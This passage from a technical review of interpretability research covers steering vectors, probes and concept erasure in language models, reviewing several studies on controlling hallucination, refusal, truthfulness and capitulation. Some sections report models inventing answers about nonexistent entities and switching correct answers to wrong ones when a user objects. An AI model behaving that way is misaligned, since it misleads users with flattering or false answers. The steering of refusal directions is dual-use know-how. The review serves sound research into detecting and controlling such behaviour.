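Adding the cognitive direction changed the wording of the replies considerably, but the cognitive rating stayed flat in all three models. Jisun tested the classifier that produced the ratings on 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. It did not reliably distinguish the replies in each pair (p = 0.16), so it may have missed a real improvement, and Jisun calls the effect unmeasurable instead of zero. The same check would be useful in any steering study that relies on automatic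 ratings.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

The clearest success in this group comes from another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker, in which they tried to make models decline questions the models would get wrong. They asked their three models 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA, such as who directed a given film, six times each and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The mean-difference vector pointed from questions with at least one correct answer among the six to questions with none. Because the models mostly said "I don't know" to the questions they never got right, the vector largely separates questions a model will decline from those it can answer.

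They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. They also steered with the direction from their family that best detected the two groups, and with a random direction. The table shows the percentage-point rise in "I don't know" replies at nearly equal K.

| Direction and type of original answer | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
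|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Best detector, uncertain errors | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Random direction, uncertain errors | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Mean difference, confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean difference, correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering replaced many uncertain wrong answers with "I don't know" and lost relatively few correct ones. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the best detector's direction worked about as well as steering with the mean difference, which was not the case for truthfulness. A probe direction can therefore steer well, but its AUROC would not have predicted for which concept.

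The random direction also had an effect, and at higher strengths it too changed uncertain errors much more than confident ones. Uncertain answers seem to change under almost any steering. The vector's advantage over the random direction is that it produces many more "I don't know" replies for the same side effect, but its stronger effect on uncertain errors does not show that it specifically targets uncertainty. The vector also did not help the models recall facts. Where a model had given a wrong answer but found the right one in another attempt, steering with the vector corrected 3 to 11 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for the random direction.

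Sadeghi and Becker also combined the two kinds of direction, using the probe to decide which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. They compared this with steering every question at a lower strength that lost the same number of correct answers. The combination increased "I don't know" replies to uncertain errors more in all three models, by 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. Selecting questions without the probe, by how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer, worked better in LLaMA, with a rise of 40 points, but lost slightly more correct answers.

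## When a push along a probe's direction moves the output

The same steering vector can change a model's output strongly in one text and hardly at all in another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains much of this variation by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the output overall. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in the current text. Alignment is how far the change favours the concept over other outputs. The effect is the product of the three, so a push can fail if any one of them is small.

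### From a push to a change in probability

Shafran and Geva measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by adding up the model's next-token probabilities for a list of tokens that express it. For refusal, the list might include "cannot" and "won't". The sum is c·p, where p is the vector of next-token probabilities and c has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

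Adding a small vector v to the activation h changes the logits z by approximately

Δz ≈ Jv.

J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers, a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which a token's logit changes as a coordinate increases.

The softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities. For a small change, the probability of token y changes by

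Δp_y ≈ p_y(Δz_y − m),

where m is the average change in the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average, and its gain is proportional to the probability it already has. Raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing.

Adding up the changes for the tokens on the list gives

c·Δp ≈ Σ_y p_y c_y(Δz_y − m) = Cov_p(c, Jv).

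This is the covariance between being on the list and the change in logit, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance always equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

c·Δp ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(c) × Corr_p(c, Jv).

The factors, from left to right, are capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Only capacity and alignment depend on the direction v, so replacing a probe direction with the mean difference cannot change responsiveness.

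Here is a made-up example with three tokens, where only "cannot" is on the list:

| Token | c | Probability | Logit change for a step of length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot" | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| "can" | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "will" | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

The weighted average of the logit changes is 0.4, and their standard deviation, the capacity, is 1.2. The responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is 0.67, so the product of capacity, responsiveness and alignment is 0.32. A step of length 0.1 should therefore raise the probability of "cannot" by 0.032, from 0.2 to 0.232. Recalculating the softmax exactly gives 0.233.

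If a different push raises the logit of "cannot" by 1 and the other two logits by 2, the alignment is −1, and "cannot" becomes less likely even though its logit has risen.

A push can also affect later words. To include these effects, Shafran and Geva calculate the same product at each later position and add up the results.

### Capacity

The square of the capacity is vᵀGv, where

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

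The matrix in brackets performs the softmax step described above. If h comes from the last layer, the rows of J are the token vectors, and G is the matrix Park and colleagues use for dual steering. With a Jacobian, G can be calculated for earlier layers too.

G also predicts how much a push disturbs the output. For a small strength α, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the push is approximately

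(α²/2)vᵀGv.

If two pushes cause the same divergence in the same text, α times the capacity must be equal for both, so any difference in their effect on the concept comes from alignment. Sadeghi and Becker equalised the divergence on neutral sentences instead, so differences in capacity could still matter on the texts they steered.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each. They took 50 concepts from the *AxBench* list and wrote 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is". GPT-4.1-mini completed each opening once for every concept and once neutrally. They computed mean differences and trained logistic probes from these texts, then scaled both sets of vectors to length one.

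The formula for the divergence was tested by pushing activations along 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128. Its predictions closely followed the actual divergence, including at positions up to 16 tokens later.

The output was sensitive to only a few directions at a time. Shafran and Geva count them with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G and measure the output's sensitivity along perpendicular axes. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because one axis dominates. The median ratio was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or about 1 per cent of the activation's dimensions. It rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. The sensitive directions also vary from text to text.

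Mean differences had 26.4 per cent more capacity than probe directions and 90.4 per cent more than random directions. Probe directions had 37.6 per cent more than random ones. Probes therefore find directions that affect the output more than random directions do, but less than mean differences do.

This gap is too small to explain why the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe in *AxBench*. Within the range where the approximation holds, a push 26 per cent stronger makes up for the probe's lower capacity, and *AxBench* tuned the strength separately for each method. Much of the difference in scores probably comes from alignment or from the effects of large pushes.

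### Responsiveness

The entries of c are zeros and ones, so its standard deviation depends only on the total probability q of the tokens on the list:

σ_p(c) = √(q(1 − q)).

This is 0.5 when q is one half, 0.1 when q is 1 per cent and 0.03 when q is 0.1 per cent. It also falls to 0.1 when q is 99 per cent, because q can't rise much further. A push can therefore have the most effect when the concept is plausible but not certain. For example, a refusal vector has little immediate effect in the middle of a recipe if no refusal word is likely to come next.

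To test whether this also holds for larger pushes, Shafran and Geva recorded the most probable 2.5 per cent of tokens before steering, then measured what share of the increase in probability went to those tokens. At strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, the share was about 94.5 per cent. Random directions gave similar results, as the softmax formula predicts. In Llama and Mistral, substantial probability went to other tokens only at strengths that badly damaged the text. In Gemma and Qwen, probability mostly stayed within the original set even at those strengths.

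However, 2.5 per cent of Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is some 3,200 tokens, enough to allow many changes of subject. The result rules out promoting tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability, but it does not show that steering is limited to the few most obvious continuations.

A push can also have a larger effect on a concept as the model generates more text. If the push makes a first related word slightly more likely and the model generates it, the next related word may be much more likely. The decomposition describes one prediction at a time and treats the words already generated as fixed.

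### Alignment

For a given text, Shafran and Geva estimate the direction with the best alignment as

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the concept's expression with respect to the activation, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The gradient g has the role that the vector r had in the earlier two-dimensional example. Apart from λ, v* is the smallest push that achieves a given change in expression, if we measure size by how much the push disturbs the output.

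They calculated v* for the same concept at positions in eight neutral texts. In early layers, the directions for different texts were almost at right angles. In later layers they were more similar, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When they used one text's best direction in another text, it achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

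This suggests that no fixed vector, whether a probe direction or a mean difference, can be close to the best push everywhere. But the test probably exaggerates the problem, because inverting G gives v* large components along directions that barely affect the output in that text. These components can do harm in another text where the output is more sensitive to them. A direction based on many texts should transfer better than one fitted to a single position.

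*FishBack* (2026) uses the same matrix G to construct steering directions that achieve a chosen change in a concept with the least disturbance to the rest of the output. In tests on three concepts involving verb forms, the median disturbance for the same change in the concept was 1.4 to 6.5 times lower than with individual baseline methods in GPT-2 small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times lower in the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. The method needs a few hundred partial runs of the model for each case, whereas adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra computation.

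Alignment with the output also helps to predict which concepts a mean difference can steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a concept at a given layer lines up with the model's output. In three models, a concept's highest score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with steering efficiency. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, five families of factual concepts were present in the activations but scored zero, and steering had no effect on them. In Llama-8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while steering whether a number is odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01.

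### When one factor is low

In one of Shafran and Geva's examples, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed activations along the mean difference for "green", one position at a time, and calculated the effect on the probability that the next word is "green". Responsiveness is the same in every case because each push acts on the same prediction.

Pushing at the word "green" has 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last position, seven positions later, even though the last position has the highest capacity. The alignment is 0.88 at "green" and only 0.14 at the last position. Because the alignment at "green" is about six times as high, its capacity must be about half that of the last position. A researcher who steered only at the last position would underestimate how much the vector can move the output.

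The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. Shafran and Geva pushed along each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's expression at the end. They called a factor high if it was in the top quarter of cases for that model, layer and concept, and low if it was in the bottom quarter.

Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness alone by 95 per cent, compared with cases in which all three factors were high. When only alignment was low, the push could reduce the concept's expression instead of raising it. When all three were low, the push had practically no effect.

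Some reduction was certain, because the effect of a small push is the product of the three factors. In the experiment, the pattern held for pushes of a realistic size, and the factors varied enough in ordinary text to make a large difference. Cases with exactly one low factor were also common, making up 26 to 31 per cent of those in the high and low groups.

Shafran and Geva also used the product of the three factors to choose where to steer while a model writes. Before each new token, they ranked all the positions so far by this product and added the mean difference at a quarter of them. A language model graded the resulting text on how clearly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The table shows the harmonic mean of the two grades, on a scale from 0 to 1.

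| Model | Random positions | Highest product | Lowest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Choosing the positions with the highest product beat choosing at random in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2 per cent on average. The vector was the same throughout, so a direction that seems weak may have been applied at the wrong positions. But the method is much slower than ordinary steering because it has to calculate derivatives before every token.

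### Probes confined to high-capacity directions

A probe can use any direction that helps it separate the examples, including directions that hardly affect the output. To prevent this, Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes". For each concept and layer, they averaged G over the training examples, including its effects on up to seven later positions. They kept the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and restricted a logistic probe to them by projecting its weights back into their span after every training step.

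They tested the probes on 50-token continuations of 16 neutral openings, graded as above. They chose each method's strength from 14 options and measured its score on openings they had not used for that choice.

| Model | Median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118 per cent |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57 per cent |
| Mistral-7B | 23 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 per cent |

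Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent to 90.4 per cent. The improvement in steering was largest in early and middle layers and came mainly from clearer expression of the concept, not better fluency.

Suppose that an ordinary probe's direction is the sum of a part that affects the output and a part that does not. Removing the second part would shorten the vector without changing the effect of a small push. If both vectors are then scaled to length one, the ordinary probe's direction has a weaker effect, but a higher strength makes up for that. Each method's strength was tuned separately, so this difference can't explain the causal probe's gain. The gain may arise because a probe trained within the subspace can no longer use the other directions to cancel noise, and so gives different weights to the directions that matter. Or a shorter push may keep the activation closer to its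 normal range, which would help at strengths where the approximation fails.

Limiting a probe to 128 directions also gives it less freedom to fit noise. Comparing it with a probe limited to 128 directions chosen another way, such as the leading principal components, would show how much of the improvement comes from this reduced capacity.

Causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less compute, so someone who only wants to steer has little reason to train a causal probe. Causal probes are more useful when the same direction has to both detect a concept and steer the model, since they detect concepts nearly as well as an ordinary probe.

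### Limits of the approximation

The decomposition is exact only for an infinitely small push. In the example with "cannot", extrapolating it to a step of length 3 would raise the probability by 0.96, to an impossible 1.16. If the logits keep rising at a constant rate, the exact softmax gives 0.91. In a real network the rate varies, because J changes as the activation moves. The three factors at the starting point are therefore more reliable for judging where steering will work than for predicting how much a strong push will change the output.

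The token lists are a second limitation. Shafran and Geva put a token on a concept's list if it appeared in the training texts for the concept and never in the neutral ones. Because there were only a few hundred neutral sentences, many ordinary words could end up on a list by accident. A word that matters to the concept also drops out if it appears in even one neutral sentence. Some concepts have no characteristic words, such as the correctness of a chain of reasoning, which Liu and Nwadike and colleagues tried to steer.

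The lists affect responsiveness and alignment but not capacity, because G does not contain c. The results for causal probes therefore do not depend on the lists. For the choice of positions, a language model graded the concept itself, so the improvement there is evidence that the lists capture something useful.

### Behaviours that one vector can steer

The three factors require derivatives of the network, but two simpler measures use only the activations from which a steering vector is computed. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested these two measures on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. The steering vector for each set was the difference between the activations at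 the two answers, averaged over 250 questions.

They measured success on 500 other questions per set by how much steering changed the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each question's difference and the steering vector. When it is high, roughly the same push suits all the questions, but when it is low, the vector averages differences that point in many directions and may suit few of the questions. Question sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

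The length of the steering vector gives a rough estimate of this agreement, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the difference for a single question was typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio. That gives about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees) for the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

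Class separation is the other measure. Braun and colleagues score the activations along the mean difference and compute

d′ = |gap between the class averages| / √(average variance within a class).

Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. For normally distributed scores, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 3 corresponds to 0.98.

This is compatible with the finding that AUROC is a poor guide to steering, because the two studies made different comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker compared several directions for the same concept and found that the best detector was rarely the best steering direction. Braun and colleagues compared behaviours, using the mean difference for each. A behaviour whose two classes separate well along the mean difference tends to be one that the mean difference can steer, although the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma-3-12B steered the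 model despite its AUROC of about 0.6.

Separation along a trained probe's direction is less informative. The thesis reports that activations from the less steerable sets overlapped along the mean difference but hardly at all along the logistic or discriminant directions. However, these directions were fitted to the same 1,000 activations used to measure separation, and in 4,096 dimensions a probe could probably have separated that many activations even if they had been labeled at random.

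Directional agreement is a fair way to compare behaviours under the same kind of prompt, but it can also mislead when used to compare kinds of prompt. The thesis compares seven ways of writing the training prompts. In some, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour came before each question. These prompts gave much more consistent differences, and ten questions were often enough to find nearly the same vector as 500. Yet their vectors did not steer better than the others, probably because every difference contained the effect of the same instruction, which raises agreement without making the behaviour easier to control.

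The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but when one steered the behaviour well, the others usually did too. Steering success therefore seems to depend more on the model and the behaviour than on the exact vector. Braun stresses that these results are correlations and do not prove that consistent differences cause steering to succeed.

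They also come from one model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar relationship in six instruction-tuned models and 38 data sets on personas, truthfulness and safety. A signal-to-noise ratio computed from the activations had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio was high when the estimated direction was close to the true one.

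### The angle between detecting and controlling

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and one that controls it. They concluded that this angle does not predict whether the behaviour can be steered, although one might expect pushing along the detecting direction to work when the angle is small.

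Galeone and colleagues began with a case in which a single direction both detects the output format and changes it. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma-2-2B always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the output vector of the opening code mark from that of the opening brace. This direction separated activations that led to the two formats. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every answer and left the JSON valid, although the added vector was only 0.6 per cent as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

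The other case was questions about made-up entities. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist, the same model often invents an answer. A logistic probe distinguished 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The mean difference detected the invented entities equally well, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more. In Shafran and Geva's decomposition, the mean difference had a negative alignment with refusal.

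*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar failure. Probes detected hallucinations in models of several designs and sizes, but pushing along the probes' directions corrected none of the hallucinations.

To measure the angle, Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from the output vectors of individual words. The detecting direction is the average vector for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". The controlling direction is the average for words of refusal, such as "cannot", minus the average for words of compliance, such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 in Gemma-2-2B, an angle of about 83 degrees, and between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested. In Gemma, it was almost the same before and after instruction tuning.

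The word lists suggest that this small but consistent similarity comes simply from words the two directions share, though Galeone and colleagues regard it as a sign of the gap between detection and control. "I" has a positive weight in both directions, "The" has a negative weight in both, and "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If all the output vectors were the same length and at right angles to each other, these shared words alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. Real output vectors are not at right angles, but the same lists would tend to give a small positive value in any model.

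The angle also did not match the models' behaviour. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest similarity of the four models, at 0.20, and refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma, at 0.12, invented answers to about 70 per cent of them. For the JSON format, which is easy to steer, a detector built from activations was almost at right angles to the controlling direction. Many different directions can detect the same behaviour in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the angle depends on the choice of detector.

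Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the controlling one and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for entities with obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible ones. Only one of 55 real questions led to a false refusal. But they compared the rotated direction with no steering, not with the unrotated detecting direction on the same questions. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80 to 90 per cent, so the results don't show that the rotation itself helped.

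They propose testing whether a direction known to control a behaviour also detects it, rather than comparing directions by angle. The JSON direction had an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction distinguished invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. With only two behaviours, these results suggest a pattern but don't establish a rule. The test also requires a direction that already controls the behaviour, so researchers can't use it to predict whether pushing along a new probe's direction will work.

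## Removing a concept along a probe's direction

Steering shows whether a model's output can respond to a direction. To test whether the output normally depends on that direction, researchers remove it by projection, replacing each activation h with h − (w·h)w, where w is the unit vector along the direction.

### What removal tests

Suppose again that the later layers compute r·h plus a constant. Adding αw changes the output by α(r·w), where the experimenter chooses α. Removing the component along w changes the output by −(w·h)(r·w), which depends on how much of the direction each activation already contains. If activations hardly vary along w, adding a large multiple of w can change the output a lot, while removing the variation does almost nothing. In that case, steering along the direction controls the output even though the model makes little use of it on ordinary inputs.

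Because activations share a common offset, deleting the whole component along w also pushes every activation by the same amount, which is a form of steering. To avoid this, we can set the component to its average by replacing h with h − (w·(h − μ))w, where μ is the average activation over all examples.

### What is left in the two-dimensional example

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference is (2, 0), and the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, is (0.78, −0.62). Removing that direction leaves only the component along (0.62, 0.78), which is perpendicular to it. The class means are still 0.62 × 2 = 1.25 apart along this line. The within-class variance there is 8.9, so a new probe has an AUROC of

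Φ(1.25 / √(2 × 8.9)) = 0.62.

In general, the gap between the class means after removal is Δμ − (w·Δμ)w, which is zero only if w points along the mean difference. In the example, removing the mean-difference direction leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe can do no better than chance.

Deleting a classifier's direction thus leaves the concept readable to a new probe and to the later layers. In a network with r = (1, 1), the outputs for examples with and without the concept differ by 2 on average, and removing the classifier's direction lowers this difference only to 1.76. For r = (1, 2), removing the classifier's direction raises the difference from 2 to 2.73. Removing the mean-difference direction instead makes the average output difference zero for any r.

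### When no linear classifier can beat a constant guess

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy and hinge loss. They also proved the converse, that if no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess for any convex loss, the class means must be equal.

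One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction within a class is its prediction at the class mean. If both classes have the same mean, they have the same average prediction, so always guessing that value does at least as well as the predictor.

For the other half, take a logistic probe that ignores the activation and always predicts the share π of examples with the concept. The gradient of its average loss with respect to the weights is

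−π(1 − π)Δμ.

If the mean difference Δμ is not zero, moving the weights a small step along it lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best.

The theorem concerns average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance after the means have become equal. Suppose every example without the concept scores 0, while examples with it score 1 two thirds of the time and −2 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 2/3. A logistic probe fitted to this data would still learn to output a constant.

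Nonlinear classifiers may also recover the concept, as in the earlier case where it depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. And the means are equal only on the data used to compute them. In Liu's study of medical errors, removing three mean differences lowered a three-way classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 per cent on the data used to compute those differences. When Liu computed them on one half of the data and tested the classifier on the other half, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

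### Erasing with the smallest change

Many linear operations make the class means equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance, and called it least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For a concept that is either present or absent, their formula simplifies to

h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

LEACE uses the discriminant direction w to score how much of the concept an activation contains, then moves the activation along the mean difference until it has the average score. Ordinary projection along w produces the same score but moves the activation along w instead, so the class means still differ.

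In the two-dimensional example, if the overall average is zero, LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂). It keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second can predict, which is mostly the shared disturbance.

| Removal | Gap between class means | AUROC of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection along the classifier's direction | 1.25 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| Projection along the mean difference | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
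| LEACE | 0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Erasing a concept can equalize mean activations over a whole data set but leave them different within subgroups. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, patients with a collapsed lung more often have a chest tube. Suppose that, after erasure, a collapsed lung shifts the average activation by t and a tube shifts it by c. The overall gap between patients with and without a tube is c + βt, where β is how much more common a collapsed lung is among patients with a tube. Erasing the tube concept makes this gap zero, so c = −βt. A linear probe can therefore still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, unless erasure has also removed the linear signal for the diagnosis. In He and colleagues' experiments, tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis.

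Belrose and colleagues found a similar effect in their own test. They erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and measured the gap in a profession classifier's rate of correct answers between men and women in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

### Repeated projection and amnesic probing

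Before this theorem, researchers removed concepts by training one probe after another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction from the activations, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. They noted that one round is usually not enough because several directions can each partly predict the same label. In the two-dimensional example, the second round would delete the only remaining direction and make all activations identical.

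*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the mean difference for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less. But it is sensitive to outliers, and INLP scored better on one standard test of bias.

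Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical information BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer's activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the version shown here, the model could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

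| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can easily detect where phrases start, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the word was visible. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the inputs. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

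For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. To check what had been lost, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained the layers after the removal. Accuracy returned to 97.3 per cent for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so INLP had destroyed other information along with the relations.

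Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier trained after INLP could still do better than always guessing the most common label. INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about where a model uses a concept.

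### A truth direction and its features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They took their truth direction from earlier work. It comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the label, so it is closer to a mean difference than to a classifier's weights. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

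They had also considered a logistic probe but rejected it because its direction depended too much on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or above for every penalty they tried. But almost none of the 30 SAE features that mattered most to the probe with the heaviest penalty were among the top 30 for the unpenalised probe.

Removing the truth direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1 per cent of the model's answers. To find out what produced this effect, Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features and removed small groups of them by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activation. They ranked the features by how closely each one's vector aligns with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, so they took their shared set of 16 from further down the two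 lists.

| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 per cent |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 per cent |
| 16 features most aligned with the direction | 6.8 per cent |
| 16 random features | 0.7 per cent |

The 16 shared features flipped two thirds as many answers as the whole direction did, though not necessarily the same answers. The best-aligned features flipped far fewer, partly because alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active. In a separate run, the researchers chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score on actual inputs, and these flipped 17.6 per cent of answers.

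General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the model always answered "True" or "False". Removing the most aligned features also flipped fewer answers than removing the shared ones, even though the most aligned features made up 13.9 per cent of the activation's length and the shared ones only 5.7 per cent. On statements not used to select the features, the shared features had a smaller advantage over those that ranked high only for alignment, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent.

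It is less clear that removal took away the model's knowledge of what is true. In a breakdown of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistency as a sign of a causal role, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so it had few "False" answers to change. Setting features to zero instead of their average also pushes every answer the same way. However, accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes made a correct answer wrong. This supports the truth interpretation, because a constant push towards "False" would not obviously single out true statements. These results come from one layer of one model.

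### Giving in to a user who objects

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied capitulation, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For each of eight models, they computed a direction as the mean difference between conversations in which the model switched and conversations about the same question in which it kept its answer. They scored each direction by its AUROC on held-out questions and set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a usable direction.

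In three of the models, they then removed the direction at every layer and counted how often the model switched on new questions.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0 per cent | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2 per cent | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8 per cent | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

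Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, reducing switches by about a quarter. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated the conversations better than shuffled labels would, so it would have counted as a discovery if a significance test were the only criterion.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that AUROC predicts whether a direction matters causally, but they decline to derive a threshold from three models. The evidence that the effect increases with AUROC is also weak. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so removing its direction may have had the same effect as in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's interval excludes such a fall, but Llama differs from Qwen in much more than AUROC, and about 13 per cent of its replies degenerated into repetition with or without the removal. Testing a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, would have been useful, but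 they postponed the test to save money.

Like the work by Braun and colleagues, the study does not compare several directions for the same behaviour in one model, so it does not show that removing the direction with the highest AUROC would be most effective.

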